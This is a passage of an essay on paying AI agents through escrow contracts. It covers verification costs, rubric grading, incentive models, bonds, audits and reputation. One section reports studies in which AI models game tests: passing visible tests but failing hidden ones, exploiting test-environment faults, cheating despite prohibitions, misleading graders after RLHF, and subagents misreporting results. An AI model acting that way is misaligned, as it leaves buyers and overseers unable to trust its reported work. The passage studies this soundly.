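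Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The researchers also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A further run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, but companies have released stronger models since. If one of these produced a good paper, an expert would still need days to confirm that it was good.

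A contract that paid only for a publishable paper would have paid these agents nothing. That seems harsh, since their code worked and the authors found a few of the minor results interesting. Paying for the experiments separately would be fairer, but the buyer would then risk paying for the wrong experiments.

### Whether a discovery is new

One earlier example is enough to refute a claim that a result is new, but an evaluator can't confirm the claim without knowing all the earlier work.

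On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching genetic data for new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd version of the enzyme. Anthropic said this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

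A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team hadn't published its findings, but it had shared key ones with Anthropic's models, which it had used for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

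Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system. It also said it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Anthropic accepted that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have discovered the pattern beside it.

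An evaluator would face three separate questions here, with very different costs:

- A specialist can find out whether anyone has published the result by searching the literature, perhaps in a day or two.
- Nobody can search every laboratory's unpublished work. In this case the earlier research came to light only because Mestre spoke up, and an escrow contract that expired two days after the announcement would have closed too soon.
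- To establish whether Claude reached the result independently, the evaluator would need Anthropic's training records and Mestre's conversations with the model.

A buyer can make novelty checkable by defining it narrowly, for instance as "no description in these three databases before 1 September". The evaluator then only has to run a search. But the buyer still bears the risk that another team has the same result and hasn't published it.

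A new result also isn't necessarily useful. Scientists don't yet know what the viral system does, or whether it could edit genes. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results were very interesting but preliminary. Finding out will take laboratory experiments, which a database search by 950 agents can't replace.

### How often experts agree

Most professional work doesn't need to be original. OpenAI's test of AI models on such work covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and journalists. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared finished pieces without being told whether a person or an AI model had produced them. Comparisons took more than an hour on average.

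Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner. Two graders who picked winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

The 71% figure is worrying for a seller whose payment depends on one expert's opinion. It may overstate the problem, because experts can disagree about which of two good pieces is better while agreeing that both are acceptable. But the experts agreed most about weak models, whose work was easier to tell from a person's, so evaluators may agree less often as sellers improve.

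The automatic grader came close to the experts on average but did worse on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models often favour their own output. The grader was also unsuitable for 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which needed internet access or software it couldn't run.

In the same study, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task, which cost $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, which cost $86. Checking cost about a quarter as much as doing the task, as expected from the verification-generation asymmetry. But GPT-5 did the same tasks for about 76 cents each, so reviewing its work cost more than 110 times as much as producing it.

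A buyer who wants expert quality has to pay for that review whether or not the work passes. Let M be the model's price, R the cost of a review, H the cost of having a person do the job, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. If the buyer tries the model once and falls back on a person when it fails, then

expected cost = M + R + (1 − w)H

For GPT-5, whose work beat the human version 39% of the time, this comes to about $307, which is $54 less than hiring the person straight away. For the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, it comes to about $402, so the buyer would have done better to hire the person from the start. A model has to succeed at least 24% of the time for its work to be worth reviewing.

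Requiring the model to beat a professional is a strict standard. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing attempts most often judged them usable but not as good as the professional's work. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. Newer models should succeed more often, which strengthens the case for using them, but the saving will stay modest as long as an expert has to review every job.

### What a rubric can measure

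A buyer can try to reduce disagreement through rubric grading, which replaces one broad question, "Is this a good brief?", with many narrow ones. Before the work begins, somebody lists the criteria and describes what would earn a low or a high score on each. A person or a model then scores the work on each criterion, and a formula combines the scores. One criterion for the market brief might be whether it states the assumptions behind its estimate of consumer spending.

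*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents rubrics for 40 research tasks, with criteria proposed by language models and revised by people. Of the 1,099 criteria, 61% concern whether the report covers what the task asked for. The criteria for reasoning and for how well a report draws its findings together all require the evaluator to compare two reports on the same question.

In one task, on Japan's elderly consumers, two different reports can both meet every requirement. One estimates the size of the whole market up to 2050 and tests how far the estimate depends on its assumptions. The other divides older people into groups, such as active retirees and those living alone, and looks for business opportunities in each. An investor might prefer the first and a travel company the second, so which is better depends partly on the buyer's purpose.

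The comparisons made a large difference. Wu and colleagues tested whether their evaluator could tell if a revised report was better than, worse than or as good as the original. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the full method scored 64.2 on 119 revisions, compared with 37.8 when the evaluator scored one report at a time. The full method also agreed with people's overall preferences in 69 of 80 pairs of reports (86%). This isn't directly comparable to the 66% for OpenAI's automatic grader, because the two studies used different tasks and different measures of agreement.

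Comparing briefs is awkward in an escrow contract, because the seller delivers only one. Ordering a second brief would double the price of the consultant's work, though it would add only $20 to the agent's. The better of two briefs may still be bad, so the contract would also need minimum requirements.

Combining the scores can also hide a lack of insight. Wu and colleagues give 30% of the total to coverage, 30% to evidence, 20% to readability and 20% to insight, which includes reasoning. They use these weights to rank AI systems, not to release payments. If a contract used the same weights, a brief with zero for insight and full marks for everything else would still score 80 out of 100. The buyer could require a minimum score for insight, but payment would then depend on the part that is hardest to grade.

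Rubrics can make much of the brief checkable, including its scope, figures and sources, and whether it states its assumptions. They also protect an honest seller, who can point to the page that meets each requirement. They are much less useful for checking the recommendation. Coverage produces long lists of criteria because it divides easily into small items, but a grader can't tick off a judgment such as "the risk is worth taking" in the same way. A long rubric may therefore mostly measure what was easy to list.

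A good rubric also costs money. Wu and colleagues' rubrics average 27 criteria per task. If a person spends five minutes writing each criterion, a rubric costs about $110. Like the comparison script, a rubric for $20 briefs is therefore worth writing only if the buyer reuses it.

### Work that convinces without being right

Graders can also all err in the same direction, because they prefer work that reads well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training a model to win human approval. People had three to ten minutes to judge the model's answers to questions about long texts, or its solutions to programming problems. The training did not make the model right more often, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs.

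The models in that experiment are long out of date, but the time limit is realistic. Ten minutes of an expert's time costs about $8, which is already 40% of the price of the agent's brief. A buyer who pays only for a quick look will probably get an opinion on how convincing the brief is.

More recent evidence is less direct. Most links in Onweller and colleagues' reports led to a working page on the right topic, which looks reassuring even when the page doesn't support the claim. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long set of instructions, mostly about formatting, its win rate against professionals rose by five points. Some of that is a real improvement, since clients need to be able to read the slides, but the gain also gives sellers a reason to work on appearance.

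Kirgis and colleagues, however, found no sign that the agents in their study had misrepresented experiments in their papers to win over the reviewers. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught the problem each time. But none of these agents was working for money, and the main agent could inspect the underlying results, which an evaluator who receives only the finished brief can't do.

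### When good advice turns out badly

As with a single forecast, the outcome of entering the country is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, and it takes years to learn. Suppose companies succeed 60% of the time when they follow good advice and 45% when they follow poor advice. If half of all briefs contain good advice, a success raises the chance that a particular brief was good from 50% to only 57%.

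A contract could delay payment until the result is known. With these odds, the buyer would pay for 45% of the poor briefs and refuse to pay for 40% of the good ones, which is only slightly better than chance. The buyer would need the results of roughly 120 independent market entries to distinguish a good adviser from a poor one with about 95% reliability. Few companies enter that many markets, and the seller may have switched to a new model long before then.

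The company may even do very well despite bad advice, for example if the brief overlooks the largest competitor and that competitor happens to go bankrupt. An analyst who reads the brief when it arrives can spot the omission, but one who reads it three years later, knowing that the company succeeded, may not think it matters.

The buyer can therefore ask the seller to include predictions that are easy to check and come due sooner, such as the price of warehouse space in six months. But accurate predictions about warehouse prices don't guarantee that the seller is right about the country.

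## What happens to the work when payment depends on a check

A contract that pays for correct warehouse prices gives the seller more reason to study warehouses than the rest of the country. Every check draws effort toward what it covers, because the seller knows what will earn the money. A small model shows when payment on a check leads to good work and when no price is high enough to produce it.

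### Three conditions for a deal

A buyer offers a price p for a job that is worth v to it if done well and nothing if done badly. The seller can work carefully, which costs k and always produces good work, or carelessly, which costs a smaller amount k₀ and always produces bad work. The buyer pays c for a check that passes a share α of bad work and fails a share β of good work. The buyer pays the seller p if the work passes. If it fails, the buyer keeps p but can't use the work.

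A careful seller gets the price with probability 1 − β, so it expects to earn (1 − β)p − k. A careless one expects αp − k₀. Careful work pays at least as well if

p(1 − α − β) ≥ k − k₀

The right-hand side is what the seller saves by being careless. The left-hand side is the price multiplied by how much care improves the chance of payment. The seller also has to cover its costs, or it won't take the job:

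(1 − β)p ≥ k

The buyer pays for the check every time, but gains v − p only when good work passes. It comes out ahead if

(1 − β)(v − p) ≥ c

The first two conditions set a minimum price and the third sets a maximum. The table applies them to the two running jobs, with v = 10, k = 4 and k₀ = 0.5 for both. All these numbers are illustrative.

| | Customer records | Market brief |
|---|---|---|
| False accepts (α) | 0.02 | 0.45 |
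| False rejects (β) | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Cost of the check (c) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Lowest price at which care pays | 3.61 | 11.67 |
| Lowest price that covers careful work | 4.04 | 5.33 |
| Highest price the buyer can pay | 9.90 | 8.67 |

The buyer and seller can agree on any price from 4.04 to 9.90 for the records. For the brief, the seller needs at least 11.67 to make careful work worthwhile, but the buyer can pay at most 8.67. No price suits both, even though both could gain from a good brief, which costs 4 to write and is worth 10.

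Suppose they go ahead anyway at a price of 8. The seller expects to earn 2 from careful work and 3.10 from careless work, so it works carelessly. The buyer gets a worthless brief and loses 4.60 on average, including 1 for the check.

The check's errors prevent the deal. Even if the check were free, the buyer's maximum would rise only to 10, still below the seller's minimum of 11.67. If the same check passed 34% of bad briefs instead of 45%, the seller's minimum would fall to 8.54 and the two could agree. Even a check that cost twice as much would allow a deal if it passed no more than 27% of bad briefs.

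Making the evaluator stricter doesn't give the seller more reason to take care unless the evaluator also becomes more accurate. Suppose it now passes only 25% of bad briefs but fails 45% of good ones. The two error rates still add up to 0.70, so care isn't worthwhile for the seller at prices below 11.67, as before. A careful seller is also less likely to be paid, and the buyer loses more good briefs. If the error rates add up to 1, as they do when the evaluator decides by coin toss, no price makes care worthwhile.

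Private retries can bring a check close to that point. If the verdicts are independent, a single retry raises a careless seller's chance of passing from 45% to about 70%, and the seller would then prefer careful work only at a price above 60.

The model also assumes that careful work is always good and careless work is always bad. If instead careful work is good with probability g and careless work with probability h, the left-hand side of the first condition becomes p(g − h)(1 − α − β). With g = 0.9 and h = 0.3, the minimum price for a careful brief rises to 19.44. The price rises because care now makes less difference to the result, so payment for results is a weaker reason to take care.

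### Paying for the part that can be measured

So far the seller has chosen one level of care for the whole job, but in practice it can be careful with the tariff rates and careless about competitors. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

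Their argument applies to an AI seller if its effort is compute, the processor time it spends searching, reading and rechecking. Let t₁ be the compute it spends on tariff rates, which the contract measures, and t₂ the compute it spends on finding competitors, which the contract doesn't. The seller receives a fixed fee plus s for each unit of t₁. It also has some reason to work on either part without extra pay, worth m per unit, such as the hope of repeat business. The compute costs

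½t₁² + ½t₂² + γt₁t₂

where γ is how much a unit of work on one part raises the cost of more work on the other. The seller adds compute to each part until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

t₁ + γt₂ = s + m

t₂ + γt₁ = m

Solving these two equations gives

t₁ = (m(1 − γ) + s) / (1 − γ²)

t₂ = (m(1 − γ) − γs) / (1 − γ²)

If γ is between 0 and 1, raising s increases the work on tariffs and reduces the work on competitors. With m = 6 and γ = ½, the seller divides its compute like this:

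| Pay per unit of tariff work (s) | Compute on tariffs | Compute on competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 |

If a unit of tariff work is worth 3 to the buyer and a unit of competitor research is worth 6, the brief is worth 36 in every row. The highest rate of pay makes the seller use 50% more compute without making the brief worth any more to the buyer.

If a unit of the first part is worth B₁, a unit of the second is worth B₂, and the seller doesn't mind risk, the rate that gives buyer and seller the largest joint gain is B₁ − γB₂. Here that is 3 − ½ × 6 = 0, so a flat fee is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom's full formula also includes risk and measurement error, which lower the best rate further when it is positive.

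How much of this applies to AI depends on γ. A teacher has only so many hours, but an agent's owner may be able to rent more processors at the same price. Then γ is close to zero, and paying for accurate tariffs doesn't harm the competitor research. A tight deadline or a fixed budget for each job would bring the conflict back. γ can also be negative. For instance, if reading customs documents turns up the names of competitors, paying for tariff work improves both parts.

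Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if the seller can move effort freely between the parts, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, any bonus for the measured part is worse than a flat fee. Even a small bonus leads the seller to put all their effort into the measured part. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. These bonuses are more common in commercial construction, where the buyer can specify and monitor quality.

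The flat fee works in their model because people will do some work without a bonus. That's reasonable to assume of an employee but risky to assume of a stranger on a blockchain, who could take the fee and deliver nothing. Escrow avoids this risk by paying only for work that passes a check, but this brings back the problem of the bonus.

They also find that an employer should put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. The company could buy its tariff table from one agent, paying only if the table passes a strict check, and buy its competitor analysis from another agent on different terms. The first agent would then have no competitor analysis to neglect, but the company would still need some reason to trust the second agent.

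### AI systems that work to the test

Coding agents show a similar gap between what a buyer measures and what it wants. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small tool for reading data files to a whole operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined features as real users would. Every leading agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the difference between the two scores grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

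*SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, pursuing a high score instead of the goal behind it. Part of the gap may come from a lack of skill, because making features work together is harder than making them work separately. Whatever the cause, the result is the same for a buyer whose payment depends on the visible tests.

A seller can also manipulate the measure itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils answers to a statewide test. METR (2026) found the same problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids.

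METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take. The answer depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
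| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The figures still show how much a result can depend on one scoring decision. An escrow contract that pays whenever the tests pass in effect uses the scoring in the last row, because it counts undetected cheating as success.

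Later tests found that rates varied widely between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the AI security company Gray Swan recorded reward hacking at a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

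The rates also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating, the lowest of any model, and Grok had 78%. A single model's rate can also vary widely between kinds of task. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports that in the first CheatBench results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on 5% of the games but on 100% of the reports and knowledge questions. The test left ready-made answers where the models could find them and didn't expressly forbid using them, so a buyer might accept some of what was counted as cheating.

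Forbidding cheating reduces it but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises and audited every attempt. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but solved the exercise honestly only 26.1% of the time. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

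If a cheated pass counts as bad work, the check in that study accepted about 21% of bad work. With α = 0.21 and the other figures for the customer records, the minimum price rises from 4.04 to 4.49. A deal is still possible because this is far below the buyer's maximum, but the brief has no such margin between the two prices.

None of these models was working for money. IT Brew links the behaviour to training, in which developers reward a model for results that a program can verify. This is much like paying a seller whenever its work passes a check, and doing so millions of times before its first job. If the habit comes from training, a buyer can't remove it by switching to a flat fee. The buyer can choose a seller whose model cheats less, but on a blockchain it may have to trust the seller's claim about which model it uses.

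### When good sellers leave

Cheap AI labour makes one part of the problem easier. Suppose an agent can write the brief at a hundredth of the earlier cost, making k = 0.04 and k₀ = 0.005. With the same unreliable check, buyer and seller can now agree on any price from 0.12 to 8.67. The seller saves so little by being careless that a small premium outweighs the saving. The buyer pays much more for the check than for the brief but still gains.

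This works only if the seller can write a good brief. A capable seller may take more care for a higher price, but a higher price won't help an incapable one do better work, and it may attract more incapable sellers. An incapable seller makes a profit whenever αp is greater than k₀. With the original costs, that means any price above 1.11 for the brief. For the records, the price would have to be above 25, more than twice what the job is worth, so the check keeps incapable sellers away.

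*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what can happen when buyers can't tell good sellers from bad, using the example of second-hand cars, whose owners know how good they are. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars of quality 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average falls again. No car sells at any price, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

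The same thing can happen to briefs. At the original costs, suppose that a share s of sellers always deliver good briefs and the rest always deliver bad ones. Without a check, a good seller needs a price of 4, and the buyer avoids a loss on average only if 10s is at least 4, so at least 40% of sellers must be good. If fewer are, the buyer offers less than 4, the good sellers leave, and only bad briefs remain.

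With a check, the buyer gains if

s(1 − β)(v − p) ≥ (1 − s)αp + c

The check on the records is so accurate that the buyer gains even if only 3% of sellers are good. With the check on the brief, at least 58% of sellers must be good for the buyer to gain, which makes the market more fragile than it would be with no check. The check on the brief costs money and rejects a quarter of the good briefs, so the buyer loses the value of those briefs and good sellers have to charge 5.33 to cover the risk of rejection. Even if this check were free, 41% of sellers would have to be good.

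The calculation doesn't justify paying in advance, because it assumes that good sellers stay good. Without a check, any seller could save money by being careless. Bad sellers would also collect the full price every time, which would probably attract more of them.

When AI labour is cheap, the required share falls to about 14%, because the buyer loses little by paying for a bad brief. But cheap labour also lowers the cost of being a bad seller, and one person can run thousands of addresses. Whether the market survives then depends on how quickly the number of bad sellers grows, which the model can't predict.

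Akerlof points out that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money that cheated buyers lose. In an agent market this second loss would be hard to see, because the ledger records only the jobs that took place and omits good sellers that left because of the price.

### A report the buyer has already read

So far the evaluator has made mistakes but hasn't lied. A buyer that evaluates its own order might lie once it has read the brief. Arrow (1962) described the underlying problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until it has the information, but by then the buyer has acquired it for free.

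In the model, failed work was useless to the buyer. Suppose instead that the buyer can use whatever it has read. It then gains v − p from a good brief if it accepts the work, and v if it rejects it. A selfish buyer that doesn't expect to deal with the seller again will reject everything, so β is 1 and no price covers the seller's costs.

The buyer could copy the customer records as easily as the brief. But a program that neither side controls can compare the files and release them only when the payment goes through, so the buyer doesn't need to see them first. That check isn't enough for the brief, because most of its value is in an argument that somebody has to read and judge. The seller could show only a sample, but it would choose the best pages.

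A buyer that can't inspect the information may rely on what similar information has been worth in the past, as Arrow suggests. *Conditional Recall* (2025) connects this to Akerlof's problem, noting that if sellers hide their information and buyers pay the average price, sellers of valuable information leave.

Unlike a human buyer, an AI agent may be able to read a report and then forget it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) tested this in a simulated marketplace. The buyer's agent gets temporary access to the information, decides whether it is worth the price, and loses all memory of anything it doesn't buy. Results improved when agents could inspect the information, and also when they had larger budgets.

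This could prevent theft if the seller can confirm that the agent forgets, but it doesn't make the agent a better judge. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) objects that the inspecting agent may still lack other information relevant to what it is reading. An agent that has never heard of the largest competitor won't notice that the brief omits that competitor. The error rates of 45% and 25% would therefore still apply, and they were enough to prevent the deal even with a free and honest check.

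Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that the paradox is less severe than it sounds, because a buyer can often know beforehand whether information is relevant. The company knows that it needs a brief on this country and this product, and a table of contents will confirm that it is getting one. In Leppälä's account, the buyer is then uncertain about whether the seller was able to find the information and whether it will pass it on reliably.

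## Contracts for work that no cheap check can settle

In the model, no price for the market brief suits both buyer and seller. The brief is worth 10 and costs 4 to write carefully or 0.50 to write carelessly, but its check passes 45% of bad briefs and fails 25% of good ones. The parties can either divide the job into parts that can be checked better, or keep the poor check and change what the seller stands to lose.

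### Splitting the job

Tomašev and colleagues call their version of the first approach "contract-first decomposition". An agent may hand over a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent splits the task, and keeps splitting until each piece fits an available check, such as a software test or a formal proof. For the brief, the pieces might look like this:

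| Piece | A check that fits | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tariff rates | Compare them with the official schedule | Whether the company would sell these products |
| List of competitors | Confirm that each one exists and sells in the country | Whether the list is complete |
| Estimate of demand | Recalculate it from the stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions are realistic |
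| Expected profit | Recalculate it from the other pieces | Whether the pieces fit together |
| Recommendation | Confirm that it follows an agreed rule, such as "enter if the profit exceeds $500,000" | Whether the rule is sensible |

The buyer can split the open questions again. For example, it can replace "Is the list complete?" with "Does the list include every company in these three trade directories?" A program can check that, but the list will still miss any competitor that appears in none of the directories. Somebody has to decide whether three directories are enough, and splitting the question further doesn't remove the need for that decision.

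The pieces can also each be correct but lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose one agent reports that a million people would buy a product at $3, a second that each unit costs $4 to make and ship, and a third that rival products sell for $5. All three are correct, but the agent that assembles the brief multiplies a million sales by a $1 margin and recommends entering the market, because $1 million is twice the $500,000 setup cost. Only 200,000 people would buy at $5, so the company loses $300,000. A buyer that foresees this problem can require every piece to use the same price, but it can't write a rule for a mismatch that nobody has thought of.

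Splitting the work into more pieces also creates more chances for a check to be wrong. If each check independently rejects 5% of good pieces and the contract pays only when all 20 pass, a seller whose work is entirely good gets paid 36% of the time. Paying for each piece separately avoids this, but the buyer may then pay for 20 pieces that are each sound but together make a useless brief.

In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, an agent that subcontracts stays liable to its buyer for everything its subcontractors deliver, which makes it responsible for the whole brief. But the buyer still lacks a way to judge the result.

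The contract can make the problem worse if it defines the job by the checks. In *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), an individual's draft protocol for contracts between agents, the acceptance test overrides the written description whenever the two conflict. This helps sellers, who know what test their work must pass and are expected to set their prices by it. But if a buyer's test covers only the five checks in the table, the seller doesn't have to deliver anything beyond what those checks cover.

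Splitting is still worthwhile for the tariffs and citations, but the competitor analysis and the recommendation need a different kind of contract.

### Money the seller can lose

*The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nobody can take an agent to court and an agent faces no meaningful penalty for breach beyond termination. A buyer could sue the agent's owner, but would first have to find out who owns the agent's address. A bond gives the seller something to lose even without a lawsuit. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a risk standard for agent transactions in which the seller posts collateral alongside the buyer's escrowed fee.

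Let D be a bond that the seller deposits before starting and forfeits if its work fails the check. A careful seller then expects to earn (1 − β)p − βD − k, and a careless one αp − (1 − α)D − k₀. Careful work pays at least as well if

(1 − α − β)(p + D) ≥ k − k₀

The bond motivates the seller as much as an equal increase in the price would, but the buyer doesn't have to pay it. For the brief, price and bond together have to reach 11.67, so a price of 7.50 with a bond of 4.17 is just enough. Both sides now benefit from a deal that was impossible at any price without the bond. The careful seller gains 0.75 × 7.50 − 0.25 × 4.17 − 4 = 0.58 on average, and the buyer gains 0.75 × 2.50 − 1 = 0.88.

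A somewhat larger bond also keeps out sellers who can't do the job. The table shows what each kind of seller earns on average at a price of 7.50.

| Bond | Careful seller | Careless or incapable seller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63 | 2.88 |
| 4.17 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 5.50 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

At this price, any bond between 5.23 and 6.50 makes bad work unprofitable while leaving good sellers something to gain. The size of the bond matters even more if the job goes to the lowest bidder, which is the default in Sharma's draft. If the bond is below 4.75, a careless seller can underbid a careful one. Above that, the careful seller can bid less because it expects to forfeit the bond less often.

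Honest sellers bear much of the bond's cost. The check fails a quarter of good briefs, so a careful seller who posts a bond of 4.17 forfeits 1.04 per job on average, about two-fifths of the 2.50 that buyer and seller could otherwise share. A bond, like a higher price, achieves nothing if the check's error rates add up to 1 or the seller secretly controls the evaluator's address.

### Who should receive a forfeited bond

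If the forfeited bond went to the buyer, a buyer that also acts as the evaluator would have a new reason to lie, even though it seems fair to compensate a buyer that paid for a check and got bad work. Accepting a good brief is worth 2.50 to this buyer, while rejecting it would bring in 4.17 if the buyer threw the brief away and 14.17 if it kept using it.

Sharma's draft therefore gives most of the money to neither party. A forfeited bond first pays the documented costs of whoever exposed the bad work, plus a bounty capped at a small fraction of the bond. The rest goes to a "neutral sink" outside the dispute. The bounty is meant to address what computer scientists call the verifier's dilemma. If bonds keep sellers honest, people who look for bad work find none and stop looking, and then the bonds no longer deter anyone.

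Tomašev and colleagues require a buyer that disputes a job to post a bond matching the seller's. Suppose a dishonest buyer challenges a good brief that it has already copied, and an independent evaluator with the same 25% rate of false rejects hears the dispute. The buyer would save 1.88 on average without a bond, but lose 1.25 on average if it had to risk a matching bond of 4.17.

Both proposals treat work as good unless somebody challenges it. Under Sharma's draft, the seller is normally paid on delivery, and a successful challenge recovers only what the seller hasn't yet spent. This is faster than ordinary escrow but weakens the buyer's position. If a careful seller spends its 7.50 immediately and the check later fails a good brief that the buyer can't use, the buyer doesn't get its money back. The buyer's average gain of 0.88 becomes a loss of 1, even if nobody cheats.

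### Auditing a few jobs at random

An expert who reads the whole brief would make fewer mistakes than the cheap check, but may cost too much to hire every time. The buyer can instead pay for most briefs without checking them and have an expert audit a random few, chosen only after delivery.

If the expert never errs and audits a share r of the briefs, a careless seller risks the price and the bond only in that share of cases. Care then pays at least as well if

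r(p + D) ≥ k − k₀

If the price is 6 and one job in ten is audited, the price and bond together must total at least 35, so the bond must be at least 29, almost five times the price. The next table also assumes that each audit costs the buyer 8. The careful seller earns 2 per brief in every row.

| Share of briefs audited | Smallest bond | Audit cost per brief | Buyer's gain per brief |
|---|---|---|---|
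| 1 in 2 | 1 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 1 in 5 | 11.50 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 1 in 20 | 64 | 0.40 | 3.60 |

Both sides do better with auditing one brief in ten than they did with the cheap check and its bond of 4.17. The obstacle is the size of the deposit. A seller with 50 briefs awaiting a possible audit would have 1,450 locked up to earn 100.

Experts also make mistakes, and large bonds make those mistakes expensive. If the auditor passes 10% of bad briefs and fails 10% of good ones, the bond has to rise to 37.75. A careful seller then loses the bond on one job in a hundred, and each loss wipes out the profit from more than 20 successful jobs. A big company could absorb these losses, but a small seller might go bankrupt before completing enough jobs to make up for one.

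### The prospect of another job

A seller that expects more work from the same buyer already has something to lose. Suppose the buyer pays 6 in advance, discovers the quality of each brief before ordering the next, and never returns to a seller that cheated. A careful seller earns 2 per job. Carelessness saves it 3.50 once but costs it all its later profits. If the seller values the next job at a fraction δ of the present one, staying careful is worthwhile when

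2δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 3.5

which requires δ to be at least 0.64. If δ is simply the chance that another job follows, the seller has to expect at least 1.75 more jobs on average. This arrangement needs no escrow or bond, and it wastes nothing on honest sellers who fail a faulty check.

The difficulty is that this assumes the buyer discovers bad work before placing the next order. If it discovers only one bad brief in ten by then, δ has to be at least 0.95, and the seller has to expect 17.5 more jobs. A company seldom buys that many market briefs. The arrangement also fails if the seller knows which job is the last, because it has no future profit to protect on that job.

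Under Sharma's draft, agents that often deal with each other can open a "contract channel", in which the buyer locks up one sum for many small jobs. After each job, both sides sign an updated balance, and the money moves only when one of them closes the channel. This reduces the cost of repeated dealings, but it doesn't help the buyer judge the work.

With a public record, a seller that cheats one buyer can lose the others as well. Tomašev and colleagues would lower a seller's score even for an error found after the dispute period, when its bond can no longer be taken. But a rival can order good work and report it as a failure, and one person can post reviews from many addresses. Sharma limits invented histories by recording only jobs that went through escrow, so someone who acts as both buyer and seller gets the price back but still pays the fees.

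### Why cheap new names cause trouble

All of this depends on the seller keeping its name. If a new address is free, a seller can cheat, abandon its record and come back as a newcomer. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much this harms a community of strangers.

Their model pairs players at random in each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Some players leave after each round and new ones take their place. When names are permanent, everyone can refuse to cooperate with a player who cheated in the previous round, and this threat sustains almost full cooperation. When players can change names freely, a cheater can escape this punishment by returning under a new one.

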